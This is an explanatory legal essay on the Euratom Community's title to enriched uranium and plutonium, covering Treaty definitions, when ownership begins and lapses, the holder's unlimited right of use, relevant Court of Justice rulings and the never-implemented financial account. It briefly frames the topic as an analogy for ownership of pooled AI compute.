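# Euratom's ownership of special fissile materials, and what legal title to pooled compute would control

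## Fissile materials, the Euratom Community and what ownership consists of

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is an international organisation whose members are the 27 states of the European Union. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it by a treaty signed in Rome on 25 March 1957, which took effect on 1 January 1958. Since then the Community has held legal title to the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries. It remains the owner while power companies, fuel factories and laboratories keep the material on their premises, load it into reactors and use it up.

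That is an odd sort of ownership, and lawyers have disagreed about what it amounts to. A similar question would arise if several states placed AI chips and data centres under a common institution, an arrangement called pooled compute. If they made the institution the owner of the hardware, someone would have to work out whether ownership gave it any say over what the machines compute.

### From natural uranium to plutonium

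Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Nearly all of it is uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning that a slow neutron can split the atom and release heat. Most reactors need uranium with between 3.5 and 5 per cent uranium-235, according to *A guide*, an explainer from the industry news service World Nuclear News. So a conversion plant turns natural uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant separates the gas into a smaller stream with a higher share of uranium-235 and a larger stream with a lower share, called depleted uranium.

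In the reactor, uranium-235 splits and releases heat, which boils water to drive a turbine. Some of the uranium-238 meanwhile turns into plutonium, which is also fissile and splits too. *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), attributes about a third of the energy from a typical reactor to this plutonium. The fuel stays in the core for three to six years. Spent fuel is about 96 per cent uranium, 1 per cent plutonium and 3 per cent high-level waste, according to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Some countries then reprocess it, chemically separating the uranium and plutonium from the waste so that fuel factories can use them again.

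Bombs use the same isotopes in purer form. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* defines highly enriched uranium as anything above 20 per cent uranium-235 and counts all of it as usable in weapons, though a weapon takes more material at lower enrichment. Most of the enrichment work is done before uranium reaches 20 per cent. Leaving losses aside, a kilogram of uranium-235 comes in about 143 kilograms of natural uranium. At 4 per cent enrichment the mixture weighs 25 kilograms, at 20 per cent 5 kilograms, and at 90 per cent a little over 1. Enriching to 20 per cent therefore removes nearly all the uranium-238 that must be removed to reach 90 per cent.

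In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021), the US-based Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes enrichment and reprocessing as the two most threatening steps of the cycle, but adds that neither by itself signals an intention to build weapons. Elsewhere, the Center reports that the IAEA assumes eight kilograms of plutonium to be enough for a first-generation bomb. It then plays down the risk from power reactors because their spent fuel is only about 1 per cent plutonium, so gathering enough for a bomb would take a very long time. But 1 per cent of a single tonne of spent fuel is ten kilograms, which exceeds the IAEA's figure. A better reason for calm is that the plutonium stays inside highly radioactive fuel until somebody reprocesses it.

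### What counts as special fissile material

The definitions stand in Article 197 of the Euratom Treaty, whose current text is the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Special fissile materials are plutonium-239, uranium-233 (a fissile isotope that reactors can breed from thorium) and enriched uranium, meaning uranium with a raised share of uranium-235, uranium-233 or both. The category also takes in "any substance containing" at least one of these isotopes. The Council, in which the member governments sit, may add others. Uranium counts as enriched when

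(uranium-235 + uranium-233) ÷ uranium-238 > the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in nature,

and the natural ratio is about 0.007. The threshold is therefore as low as it could be. Uranium at 1 per cent is special fissile material, and so are power-station fuel at 4 per cent and bomb material at 90. The 20 per cent line, which matters so much to people who worry about weapons, plays no part in the definition.

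Source materials are natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, whether as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate. The Community does not own them. Article 197 expressly excludes them from the special category. Without that exclusion, the words "any substance containing" could cover natural uranium, which contains some uranium-235. Enrichment splits a consignment of natural uranium between the two categories. The enriched stream becomes special fissile material, while the depleted stream remains source material.

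### The Community and its institutions

To own anything, an organisation must be a legal person. Article 184 gives the Community that status, separately from the European Union, and under Article 185 it can acquire and dispose of property and go to court in every member state, with the Commission representing it. It has no separate governing institutions. The member states merged its original Commission and Council with those of the other European Communities in 1967, and under Article 106a most of the Union's institutional rules now apply to Euratom as well. The Commission is the executive. It proposes legislation, has a supervisory role and employs the nuclear inspectors. The Council takes the largest decisions, several of them only by unanimous vote. Disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

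The Euratom Supply Agency, a body unique to Euratom, has legal personality and financial autonomy, but the Commission gives it directives, can veto its decisions and appoints its Director General. It has operated since 1 June 1960, according to the Agency's *Legal basis*, and is based in Luxembourg. The European Union's official profile, *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*, puts its staff at 17 and describes it as the only body that can sign contracts for the supply of nuclear materials in the Union. The Agency handles contracts and does not try to run the fuel industry, which would take far more staff.

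Under Article 196, an "undertaking" is any enterprise or institution, public or private, that carries on all or part of its activities in the member states within the field in question. State-owned utilities, private fuel manufacturers and universities with research reactors all qualify, as do foreign companies that do some of their nuclear business inside the Community. An undertaking that has special fissile materials properly in its possession is the holder of those materials. A member state or a private individual can also be a holder.

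### Supplies, safeguards and property

Article 2 lists the Community's tasks, and three neighbouring items correspond to three chapters of the Treaty. The Community is to ensure that all users receive a regular and equitable supply of ores and nuclear fuels. It is to make certain, by supervision, that nuclear materials are not diverted from their intended purposes. Under Article 2(f), it is to "exercise the right of ownership conferred upon it with respect to special fissile materials".

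Chapter 6 (Articles 52 to 76) deals with supplies and is based on the principle of equal access for all users. It is implemented by the Supply Agency, which has first claim on materials produced in the Community, known as the right of option, and an exclusive right to conclude supply contracts.

Chapter 7 (Articles 77 to 85) deals with safeguards, the accounting and inspection the Commission uses to check that materials stay in their declared use. The user, who operates the plant, declares what the material is for, and the Commission compares the records and the material with that declaration. It can send inspectors and punish breaches.

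Chapter 8 (Articles 86 to 91) deals with property. Article 86 vests special fissile materials in the Community, and Article 87 gives holders the right to use and consume them. Articles 88 and 89 require the Agency to keep a financial account of the materials' value. Article 90 allows the Council to adjust the ownership provisions, but only unanimously, on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the European Parliament. Article 91 leaves ownership of everything else to the law of each member state.

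Chapters 6 and 7 also cover ores and source materials, which the Community does not own. The Commission can inspect a store of natural uranium, and the Agency can claim an exclusive right to contract for it. Their powers over natural uranium therefore do not depend on ownership, and the question is whether ownership adds anything to those powers for enriched uranium and plutonium.

The drafting history suggests that the negotiators thought it did. According to *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, from CVCE, a Luxembourg centre for the history of European integration, the French delegation treated Euratom's ownership and supply monopoly as non-negotiable. Publicly, the French defended this as the way to guarantee equal access and effective control, but in CVCE's judgement their main aim was to stop West Germany from developing an independent atomic industry. The Germans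 wanted to promote their own industries and resisted. The dispute ended only when the heads of government and foreign ministers of the Six met in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957 and agreed that Euratom would own "special" fissile materials and no others.

### Title, possession and the bundle of powers

One party can have title to a thing while another has possession of it. When a car is leased, the leasing company has title. The driver has possession, or physical custody, and can drive the car and lock other people out of it. If a thief takes the car, the thief has possession without any right to it, and the leasing company's title is unchanged. Because title is a legal fact, inspecting the car doesn't reveal who owns it.

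Lawyers often handle such cases by treating ownership as a bundle of separate powers and burdens that different people can hold at the same time. A. M. Honoré's essay "Ownership" (1961) gives the classic list, dividing one person's full ownership of a thing into eleven "incidents". The owner may possess the thing, use it, manage it (decide who uses it and how), take the income from it, and sell it or use it up. The owner is secure against having it taken away, can pass it on to heirs, and holds it without a time limit. Ownership also carries two burdens, since the owner must not use the thing harmfully and creditors can have it seized for the owner's debts. Finally, when other people's rights in the thing end, those rights return to the owner. Honoré did not think that a person needed all eleven to count as an owner.

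A shorter list is enough for nuclear fuel. The one below merges management with use and separates the power to sell the fuel from the power to use it up. It also adds the risk of loss, which is not among Honoré's eleven incidents, because the Euratom Treaty expressly provides for it.

| Element | What it covers | Who has it in a typical car lease |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Having the thing in one's custody and keeping others off it | The driver, until the lease ends |
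| Use | Putting the thing to work, and deciding how and by whom | The driver, within the limits of the contract |
| Income | What the thing earns when others pay for it | The leasing company, as rent |
| Consumption | Using the thing up or destroying it | The driver for ordinary wear; otherwise the leasing company |
| Disposal | Selling, transferring, pledging or exporting the thing, or deciding who receives it | The leasing company |
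| Security against seizure | Protection from having the thing taken away | Both: the driver as long as the rent arrives, the company against everyone else |
| Risk of loss | Being the poorer if the thing burns or loses value | The driver or an insurer for accidents; often the leasing company for a fall in second-hand prices |

The leasing contract determines most of the right-hand column, and ownership itself determines very little. If the leasing company caps the mileage or forbids taxi work, it has kept a reserved power, which is a specific power that an owner holds back when it grants use to someone else. Without those clauses, the company would still own the car but would have no say in where it went.

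A later article, *'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'*, refines Honoré's list by combining it with the work of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. It treats the bundle as a set of rights, privileges, powers and immunities, each matched by a legal position that someone else holds. If the leasing company has a power to take the car back, for example, some driver must be liable to lose it. Anyone who claims that an owner has a power should therefore be able to identify the person subject to it.

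Others, such as the legal philosopher James Penner, reject the bundle altogether. Penner argued in 1996 that property is essentially a right to exclude others from a thing, and that an owner without that right has lost the part that matters. He may be right about what the word "property" means. But the bundle has a practical advantage when one party holds title and another has custody, because we can identify who holds each power without first deciding who counts as the owner.

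The comparison with a leased car is misleading in one respect. At the end of the lease the driver returns a worn but recognisable vehicle, so Honoré's last incident, the return of all rights to the owner, applies to something that still exists. A fuel assembly spends up to six years in a reactor, and by then most of the uranium-235 the utility paid for is gone. An owner that has granted someone else the right to consume the fuel may have nothing of the original left to get back.

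## Which materials the Community owns, and when its title begins and ends

Under Article 86 of the Treaty, "Special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." This right extends to all such materials that anyone has "produced or imported", as long as the safeguards in Chapter 7 apply to them. The Community's title can end when the fuel is burned, but also in other ways.

On its own, the first sentence of Article 86 would make the Community the owner of all plutonium in its territory, including the plutonium in warheads. Whether the Community's title reaches that far depends on whether the second sentence limits the first or adds to it. The English "shall extend to" allows either reading. The German text, reproduced in gesetze.legal's *Artikel 86 EAGVtr*, has "umfasst" ("comprises"), which sounds more like a full statement of what the right contains. German is also one of the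 four languages in which the founding states drew up the Treaty, while English became an authentic version only later. In *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom* (1961), Mathijsen, then a legal adviser at Euratom, wrote that the Community owns only material subject to its control, and that its property rights end where its power to control ends. That must be right, since otherwise the condition about safeguards would have no effect.

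### Title without a sale

The Community acquires title automatically, by operation of law. When a Dutch plant enriches uranium for a Dutch power station, or a Spanish utility imports fuel from the United States, the Community becomes the owner without buying anything, taking delivery or signing a document. This happens even if the utility has paid the American supplier in full. In return for the title, the Treaty provides only a bookkeeping credit under Article 89.

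Two of the supply provisions in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* confirm that the Community does not have to buy special fissile materials to own them. Under Article 57, when the Supply Agency exercises its right of option, it acquires only the right to use and consume materials that the Community owns, but it acquires ownership of everything else. This distinction would be pointless if the Agency had to buy title to enriched uranium. Under Article 62, the Agency credits newly produced material to the Community in the accounts even if it has not exercised its option. Although the Community owns this material, Article 62 leaves it with the producer, who may store it with the Agency's authorisation, use it for his own requirements or pass it to connected companies.

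The producer or importer must be "a Member State, a person or an undertaking", a condition that matters mostly for foreign companies. The Court of Justice interpreted "undertaking" narrowly in 2006, in a dispute involving Siemens, the bank UBS and the Brazilian company Industrias Nucleares do Brasil. Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) reprints the ruling. A foreign company does not become an undertaking merely by supplying uranium to an enrichment plant in the Community, buying the enriched product, storing it there, or trading in enriched uranium already stored there.

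### Defence material

The Community owns special fissile materials only if they are subject to safeguards, so it does not own the uranium and plutonium in French nuclear weapons. Under Article 84, safeguards apply whatever the material is for, with one exception. They may not extend to materials for defence that are "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose", or that have been so processed and are in a military establishment "in accordance with an operational plan".

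An intention to use material for military purposes is not enough to trigger the exception. Plutonium that a government has earmarked for bombs stays under safeguards, and stays Community property, until someone starts processing it specially for that purpose. The holder can therefore end the Community's title by its own act, because Article 84 does not require the Community's consent. The Community apparently regains title if a state takes plutonium out of a warhead and puts it into a civil reactor, because the plutonium is then material that a member state has produced and that is subject to safeguards, which is all that Article 86 requires.

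The Court of Justice drew a broader line between civil and military uses in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-61/03). The case concerned Jason, a reactor that the British Ministry of Defence ran at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996 to train staff and support research on submarine propulsion. The Commission wanted data on the plan for disposing of radioactive waste from the reactor's dismantling, and relied on Article 37, which obliges member states to supply such data. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was an indivisible aim, whether the source was civil or military. Britain replied that the whole Treaty covered only civil uses.

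The judges agreed with Britain. They pointed to the peaceful aims in the preamble and compared the Euratom Treaty with the treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same six states signed on the same day. That treaty allows its members to depart from the rules to protect their defence interests. The judges found no such exception in the Euratom Treaty and inferred that military activities lay entirely outside it. They dismissed the case on 12 April 2005 (Times Higher Education, *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety*, 2005). Nuclear Engineering International called the ruling a surprise, because an advocate general, one of the officials who advise the Court, had recommended the opposite. Vogelaar (1959) had already addressed the question in *Defining the Scope of the Euratom Treaty*, which set out the Treaty's peaceful and military limits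 for the members of the Commission little more than a year after it took effect.

The Jason case was about waste data rather than property, but the judgment probably widens the military exclusion from Community ownership. Article 86 is part of the same Treaty, and a treaty that does not apply to military activities can hardly make anyone the owner of the material used in them. Under Article 84 alone, the Community might have owned the fuel in a naval training reactor, because it is not obvious that such fuel has been "specially processed" for defence or that a college holds it under an operational plan. The 2005 judgment makes that claim to ownership hard to maintain.

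The judgment has no bearing on a civil power station in a country that also has weapons. It also does not establish when civil material becomes military, and Article 84 remains the only rule on that point. Marking that change may also be the best explanation for why the Treaty needs an express exception for defence material if, as the Court reasoned, it never applied to military matters.

### Enrichment and reactors

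If a utility sends 8.1 kilograms of natural uranium to an enrichment plant and the depleted stream contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235, the plant can make 1 kilogram at 4 per cent, leaving 7.1 kilograms of depleted uranium. Under the Treaty, the Community owns the kilogram of enriched uranium, while national law governs the natural uranium beforehand and the depleted uranium afterwards. The Treaty's definition of special fissile material covers even slight enrichment. However, according to eu.caselaw.bg's *Дело C-123/04* (2006), a page in a Bulgarian database, the German court that referred the 2006 case asked whether low-enriched uranium might count as source material and whether enrichment was "production". The Court did not answer either question.

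Mixing the two streams back together would produce 8.1 kilograms of uranium with the natural share of uranium-235. That is source material, so the Community's title would end even though the uranium had never left the plant. Nobody would do this to good fuel, because it would waste the enrichment work.

Plutonium has no previous owner, because it is created in the reactor core. The Community acquires title to it as it forms, even in reactors that run on natural uranium, which is not Community property when the operator loads it. The operator has "produced" the plutonium simply by running the reactor. In an ordinary power reactor, much of the plutonium then splits inside the sealed fuel rod where it formed, so the Community gains and loses title to it there.

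It is less clear how much of the rod the Community owns along with the plutonium. The words "any substance containing" in Article 197 could cover the whole rod, but the same paragraph excludes source materials, which could leave the remaining natural or depleted uranium with its previous owner. Neither phrase clearly prevails. If a reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the uranium, the Community plainly owns the plutonium, but it owns the recovered uranium only if the uranium's share of fissile isotopes is still above the natural level.

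### Foreign customers and fuel in transit

Companies outside the Community can send uranium to a plant inside it for enrichment and take the product home. Under the last paragraph of Article 75, if the plant returns the material to the customer, or to someone outside the Community whom the customer names, safeguards still apply, so the Commission can inspect the material. Chapter 8 does not apply, so the Community does not own it.

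The 2006 ruling gave this exception a broad scope. The judges held that enrichment counts as processing, and that the customer need not get the same atoms back, provided the quantity and quality correspond to what it supplied. The exception applies even if the enrichment company takes title to the raw material on delivery and transfers title to the product at the end. One of two identical cylinders in the same yard could therefore be Community property and the other not, depending only on the contracts. If the foreign customer sold its cylinder to a Community utility, the material would no longer be going back outside the Community, and Article 86 would presumably apply.

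Fuel shipped from France to Germany is not imported, so the Community's title continues. The Treaty is less clear about fuel in transit between two foreign countries, such as a shipment that spends a week in a Belgian port. That shipment is in the territory of a member state, where safeguards apply. But the Treaty doesn't define "imported", and if every company with a claim to the fuel is foreign, it is difficult to name the member state, person or undertaking that imported it. The Community probably does not own such a shipment, though the wording could support the opposite view.

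According to Mathijsen, people at first thought that Article 86 prevented the Community from importing leased material, because the foreign lessor's ownership would conflict with the Community's. The Community would have had to buy the material instead, which cost more at the time. Mathijsen argued that the drafters could not have intended this, and that the Community could hold title to material that someone else also owned. His solution is practical, but Article 86 has no provision for shared ownership.

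### Waste and exports

The Community's title to an atom of uranium-235 ends when the atom splits, because the atom no longer exists. But the Community still owns the spent fuel, which remains a special fissile material because it contains plutonium.

Euratom's ownership seems to lapse eventually. In *Fragen für die Anhörung zu EURATOM am 21. März 2012*, written answers for a hearing in the German parliament, Grunwald (2012) stated that Euratom no longer owns waste that is ready for final disposal. He had been a senior lawyer in the Commission's Legal Service, so his view carries weight, but Chapter 8 contains no such rule. Read literally, the phrase "substance containing" plutonium-239 covers waste with traces of plutonium. The safeguards condition is the most plausible explanation, because title would end once the waste was in a form that no longer needed accounting for. This explanation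 is less certain for spent fuel that goes into a repository whole, with its plutonium still inside.

Grunwald argued that the Community's responsibility for the waste continues after its ownership ends, because its task of protecting people from radiation has no time limit. He thought it should consider a joint repository, and he criticised a 2011 directive that makes each member state responsible for its own waste.

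The Community's title can also end through export. Special fissile materials may be exported only through the Agency and with the Commission's authorisation, but the Treaty doesn't specify when the title passes to the foreign buyer. Since Chapter 7 safeguards apply in the territories of the member states, the title presumably ends when the material leaves those territories permanently. The Community seems to keep its title to material sent abroad only for processing, because Article 75 exempts such contracts from the supply rules but excludes Chapter 8 only for the foreign customers described above.

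Smuggled material is a hard case for the link between title and safeguards. Mathijsen thought that the Community, as owner, could reclaim material moved out without authorisation. But he also wrote that its property rights end with its power to control, and its inspectors have no power in a foreign warehouse. The two statements are consistent only if "subject to the safeguards" refers to material that ought to be under safeguards, whether or not inspectors can reach it. That is the more sensible reading, since otherwise a thief could end the Community's title by taking the material abroad. Chapter 8 has no rule for a member state that leaves the Community, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

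### National law and the power to change the rules

Under Article 91, national law governs the ownership of everything the Community does not own, including reactors and their buildings, natural and depleted uranium, the plutonium in French warheads, and a foreign customer's cylinders while they are in the Community. National law must therefore determine who owns a batch of waste when the Community's title to it ends. The Treaty does not specify whether the new owner is the company in possession, the utility that paid for the fuel or the state.

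The Council can change the ownership rules under Article 90 "where new circumstances so require". A member state or the Commission may ask for a change, and the Commission must examine any request from a member state. As Grunwald noted, the procedure needs no intergovernmental conference and no ratification by national parliaments, which makes it much quicker than an ordinary treaty amendment. But the Council must be unanimous, so a single government can block a change.

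The Council does not appear ever to have used this power. Grunwald (2010), in *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts*, found that the Lisbon Treaty and all earlier revisions had left the Treaty's central provisions unchanged, and the consolidated text of 2016 shows no amendment to Chapter 8. This is not proof, since the consolidated text might not include a Council decision, but it probably would include a change to who owns Europe's plutonium. According to Grunwald, five governments (Germany, Ireland, Hungary, Austria and Sweden) called for a conference to update the Treaty.

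The Council can enlarge what the Community owns more easily by adding other fissile materials to the definition in Article 197, which takes only a qualified majority. Article 86 would then give the Community title to any of those materials under safeguards, as it does with plutonium, even in a member state that had voted against the addition.

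## The operator's right to use and consume, and who bears gains and losses

The Community pays nothing for its title to special fissile materials, and the value of that title depends mostly on Articles 87 to 89 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Article 87 gives holders "the unlimited right of use and consumption" of materials that "have properly come into their possession", as long as they meet the obligations the Treaty imposes on them. Articles 88 and 89 add a financial account that determines who gains and who loses when the materials change in value.

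### Coming properly into possession

The Treaty does not define "properly". A thief plainly fails the condition. A utility meets it when it receives fuel under a contract that the Supply Agency has concluded, and so does the operator of a reactor in which plutonium forms, although no contract covers the plutonium.

Material that a company buys openly but in breach of the Treaty's supply rules is harder to classify. A working paper that the European Parliament published in 2002 names France first among the member states that disregarded the duty to submit supply contracts to the Agency. If that breach made possession improper, French power stations would have spent years burning Community property without any right to it. Nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion. The wording would allow it, but it is more natural to read "properly" as ruling out theft, fraud and smuggling, and to treat a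 breach of the supply rules separately, with its own remedies.

The condition also seems to apply only at acquisition, since the material must "have come" into the holder's possession properly. A utility that receives its fuel lawfully and later falsifies its records has broken its safeguards obligations, and the Commission can punish it. But because the utility acquired the fuel properly, the offence does not by itself remove its right to use it.

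Article 87 gives the right to use and consume the material to whoever possesses it, regardless of who paid for it. Read literally, this would let a fuel factory use up the enriched uranium that a utility had sent it to make into rods. The contract between the two companies forbids that, so Article 87 must govern only the relation between the Community and whoever has the material, leaving the companies' dealings with each other to contracts and national law.

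### How unlimited the right is

Because the right is "unlimited", the Community cannot impose most of the terms a lessor normally would, such as rent for the fuel, an end date, or a restriction to a particular reactor. Unlike a lessor, it also has no contract with the utility in its capacity as owner, so it cannot add such terms later. The only limits in Article 87 are obligations imposed "by this Treaty", so a new restriction needs a legal basis in some other chapter.

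Article 87 names three sets of obligations. Safeguards keep the holder to its declared use, but the holder chooses that use. The Agency's right of option does not affect how a reactor operator burns fuel it already has. The health and safety rules protect workers and the public from radiation, and they apply in the same way to a hospital's X-ray machines, which the Community does not own. Without Article 86, a utility that bought its fuel outright could still be subject to all of these duties.

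The list begins with "in particular", so other Treaty obligations also apply. National law adds restrictions, because a utility needs a licence from its own government to load fuel into a reactor. The right to consume fuel does not include a right to run a power station, and Article 87 did not prevent Germany from closing its last three power reactors in April 2023.

### A tax on burning someone else's property

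A dispute over a German tax brought the division between owner and user before the Court of Justice. From 2011 through 2016, Germany charged nuclear operators €145 for every gram of fissile plutonium or uranium they used to generate commercial electricity, according to the press release *German duty on nuclear fuel is compatible with EU law* (2015). The tax fell due when an operator first used a fuel assembly in a chain reaction. Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, which ran the Emsland power station in Lingen, loaded fuel in June 2011 and faced a bill of more than €154 million, equivalent to the tax on a little over a tonne of fissile isotopes.

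In *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems* (2015), the judges rejected one of the company's several arguments against the tax, that Germany could not tax the fuel because it belonged to the Community, whose property is exempt from direct taxes. They accepted that the Community owned the fuel under Article 86, but Article 87 gave the holder the right to use and consume it, and Germany was taxing the use. The judges also held that the Treaty does not require member states to maintain or increase their use of nuclear fuel, or prevent them from making that use more expensive.

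Advocate General Szpunar had recommended the same result in *Opinia M. Szpunara* (2015), writing that the charge resembled a tax on the operators' business more than a tax on a product. The operators owed the charge and bore its cost, and it did not affect the Community in any way.

This reasoning depends on how Germany designed the tax. An annual tax on the value of stored fuel would have been a harder case, because the utility would have owed money without using any fuel. The judges could not then have relied on the distinction between the fuel and its use, and the Community's immunity might have mattered.

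At the hearing, the company also argued that under German law, goods subject to this kind of tax serve as security for payment, so the Community could end up guaranteeing an operator's tax debt with its own uranium. The judges declined to rule on this because the company had raised it so late and the file contained too little information. Szpunar thought that even if the company was right, the German courts would at most refuse to enforce the security, and the tax itself would stand. It is therefore still unclear whether a tax office could seize the Community's fuel for a utility's unpaid tax.

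### What consumption leaves for the owner

Civil-law systems, which descend from Roman law, have long separated ownership from use. They do this mainly through usufruct, a right to use another person's property and keep what it yields. A widow with the usufruct of an orchard may sell the apples but must leave the trees standing, and the owner eventually gets the orchard back. Article 578 of the French Civil Code still requires the user to preserve the substance of the thing.

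That arrangement doesn't work for wine or grain, because using them consumes them. Roman law therefore developed a variant for consumable goods, which lawyers now call quasi-usufruct. The recipient could use the goods up but had to give security for returning an equivalent. Modern codes kept the idea but differ on the details. Under Article 587 of the French code, the user must give back the same quantity and quality, or the value at the date of return. Under section 1067 of the German Civil Code, the user becomes the owner of the goods and later pays what they were worth at the start. Under both codes, the person who gave up the goods has a claim against the user.

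The holder's right to nuclear fuel under Article 87 is neither an ordinary usufruct nor a quasi-usufruct in the German form. An ordinary usufruct would require the holder to preserve the fuel, which Article 87 allows it to consume. The Community also remains the owner while the holder uses the fuel up, whereas in a German quasi-usufruct ownership would pass to the holder. Nothing in Article 87 requires the holder to replace what it has burned.

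The holder's right of use also has no fixed end date, because under Article 87 it lasts as long as the holder has the material. A usufruct, by contrast, normally ends when the user dies, and in France a company's usufruct lasts at most thirty years. Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century Roman textbook, explains that ownership would be useless if the right of use never returned to the owner. By that standard, the Community's ownership looks close to useless.

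The Community still owns the spent fuel, including its plutonium, which looked valuable in 1957 because planners expected a new generation of reactors to run on it. But Article 87 lets the operator who produces the plutonium use and consume it on the same unlimited terms as the uranium, and the Community has to wait for whatever is left. The Community therefore lacks the claim on the plutonium that could have made it reasonable for an owner to let others burn the uranium.

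Any compensation for the owner would therefore have to be in money, and the Treaty provides for this in Articles 88 and 89.

### The financial account

Article 88 requires the Supply Agency to keep a "Special Fissile Materials Financial Account" in the Community's name. It works like a current account between the Community and each holder. The Agency credits a holder with the value of material that the holder has produced or imported when the Community becomes its owner (Article 89(1)(b)), and debits the holder with the value of material that the Community leaves in the holder's possession (Article 89(1)(a)).

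Suppose a utility imports fuel worth €40 million. The Community becomes the owner, so it credits the utility with €40 million. The fuel stays at the power station, so the Community also debits the utility €40 million, and the balance is zero. Now suppose the uranium price drops, the fuel is worth only €30 million, and the utility returns it unused to the Community. The table shows the entries in millions of euros. A positive balance is money the Community owes the utility.

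| Event | Credit to the utility | Debit to the utility | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Community becomes the owner of the imported fuel | 40 | | 40 |
| The Community leaves the fuel with the utility | | 40 | 0 |
| The fuel's value falls to 30 | | | 0 |
| The utility returns the fuel | 30 | | 30 |

Under Article 89(3), a balance is payable as soon as the creditor asks for it. The utility paid its supplier €40 million and can claim €30 million, so it has lost €10 million. The Community pays €30 million and has fuel worth €30 million, so it has lost nothing. If the price had risen to €50 million, the Community would have owed €50 million and the utility would have gained €10 million.

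Article 89(2) requires this outcome. The holder bears every loss and keeps every gain, and the Agency must record changes in value so that the Community neither gains nor loses. If the Agency instead reduced the utility's debit to 30 million when the price fell, but left the original credit at 40 million, the utility would have a balance of 10 million in its favour, and the Community would be paying for the fall in price while the fuel was still at the power station.

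Burning the fuel leaves the utility's account at zero. The spent fuel is worth nothing, and the utility has borne the €40 million loss as a cost of making electricity. Article 87 therefore doesn't need to require the holder to replace what it consumes. The utility bought the fuel with its own money, the Community took title without paying, and the two entries cancel out.

It would be different if the Community supplied the fuel from its own stock. Article 6 allows the Commission to do this for research programmes, so the user might be a university with a research reactor instead of a utility. Suppose the Commission delivers enriched uranium worth €2 million. The university receives a debit for that amount and no credit, since it did not import or produce the material. It owes the Community €2 million, even after it has burned the uranium. If it returns the uranium unused when the value has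 fallen to €1.5 million, it still owes €500,000. In this case the Treaty works almost exactly like the German rule for consumable goods, because the user is liable for the starting value.

Article 6 also lets the Commission supply material "free of charge", which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory debit. Perhaps the Commission can decide never to ask for the money. Article 6 covers only materials that the Commission "has available". The drafters seem to have meant more than title by this, since the Community owns every utility's enriched uranium but the Commission can hardly give it away to a university.

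The Agency could also hold fuel. If it buys and sells for its own account, Article 89(4) treats it as an ordinary undertaking, so it would bear any fall in the price of its stock, and the Community's account would still balance.

### When title starts to cost money

The Community's title costs it nothing only while the material stays with the holder who produced or imported it. If the Community takes the material back, it owes the full current value and takes over from the holder the risk that the price will fall. An institution that built up a reserve by recalling fuel it already owned would therefore pay as much as if it had bought the fuel on the market.

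Articles 86 to 89 do not give the Community a general power to recall fuel. They provide for an entry when a holder "restores" material, but do not specify when a holder must do so or whether the Community must accept material that a holder wants to return.

The Treaty has no express rule on returning fuel with a negative value, and this gap could be expensive. Spent fuel may cost more to store and bury than its plutonium is worth. If a utility could return such fuel at a value of zero, the Community would take over the disposal bill without being paid for it. Article 89(2) is an argument against this because it puts any loss on the holder. To be consistent, the Agency would have to enter a negative value, and the utility would have to pay the Community to take the fuel.

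### The account that nobody opened

The Agency never kept the account. When Glyn Ford, a British member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it existed, the Commission replied that Articles 88 and 89 "have never been implemented". The European Parliament working paper reprints the reply and dates it to July 1998 in a footnote, but the question's number, H-118/88, suggests 1988.

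The Commission attributed the lack of a financial account to decisions that it and the Council took between 1958 and 1960, in light of the circumstances when the Agency was being set up. It added that the lack of an account had caused no practical difficulties and that no member state had asked for one. The safeguards staff in Luxembourg kept a complete record of the special fissile materials in the Community, but this was an inventory of the material and not the financial account that Article 88 requires.

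The claim that there were no practical difficulties is believable, because the Agency would have been recording a market in which the Community did not take part. For fuel that a utility imports and burns, the account would have contained pairs of entries adding up to zero. It would have shown a balance only if the Community had supplied material or taken some back, or if the Agency had used its right of option to acquire material for distribution, which the same working paper reports it never did.

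Article 88 is mandatory, and the Council can change it only by the unanimous procedure in Article 90. The Commission's reply refers to decisions of the Council and Commission but does not mention that procedure. The official database of European law still lists Article 88 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* as in force, so a utility that handed fuel back today could probably still claim its value. The Agency's failure to keep the accounts can hardly cancel a debt that arises under the Treaty.

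The omission carries no penalty. In 1995 the British MP Llew Smith asked which facilities of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority had faced sanctions for infringing Article 88. The minister, Charles Wardle, replied that the article contained no provision for sanctions (Hansard 1995). The duty to keep the account belongs to the Agency, so a British laboratory could not have infringed it.

### Fuel on the balance sheet

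The Agency's published accounts give no sign that it has opened the account since then. The Euratom Supply Agency (2020) reported total assets of €740,564 at the end of 2019, including €711,493 in cash and €18,304 in computer hardware. The table of contents has no heading for fissile materials. The fuel in the example above would be worth 54 times the Agency's total assets. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because Article 88 requires an account in the Community's name and the Agency's accounts are separate from the consolidated accounts of the European Union. But they do show that the Agency, which is in charge of the Community's uranium, has far too little money to buy it back.

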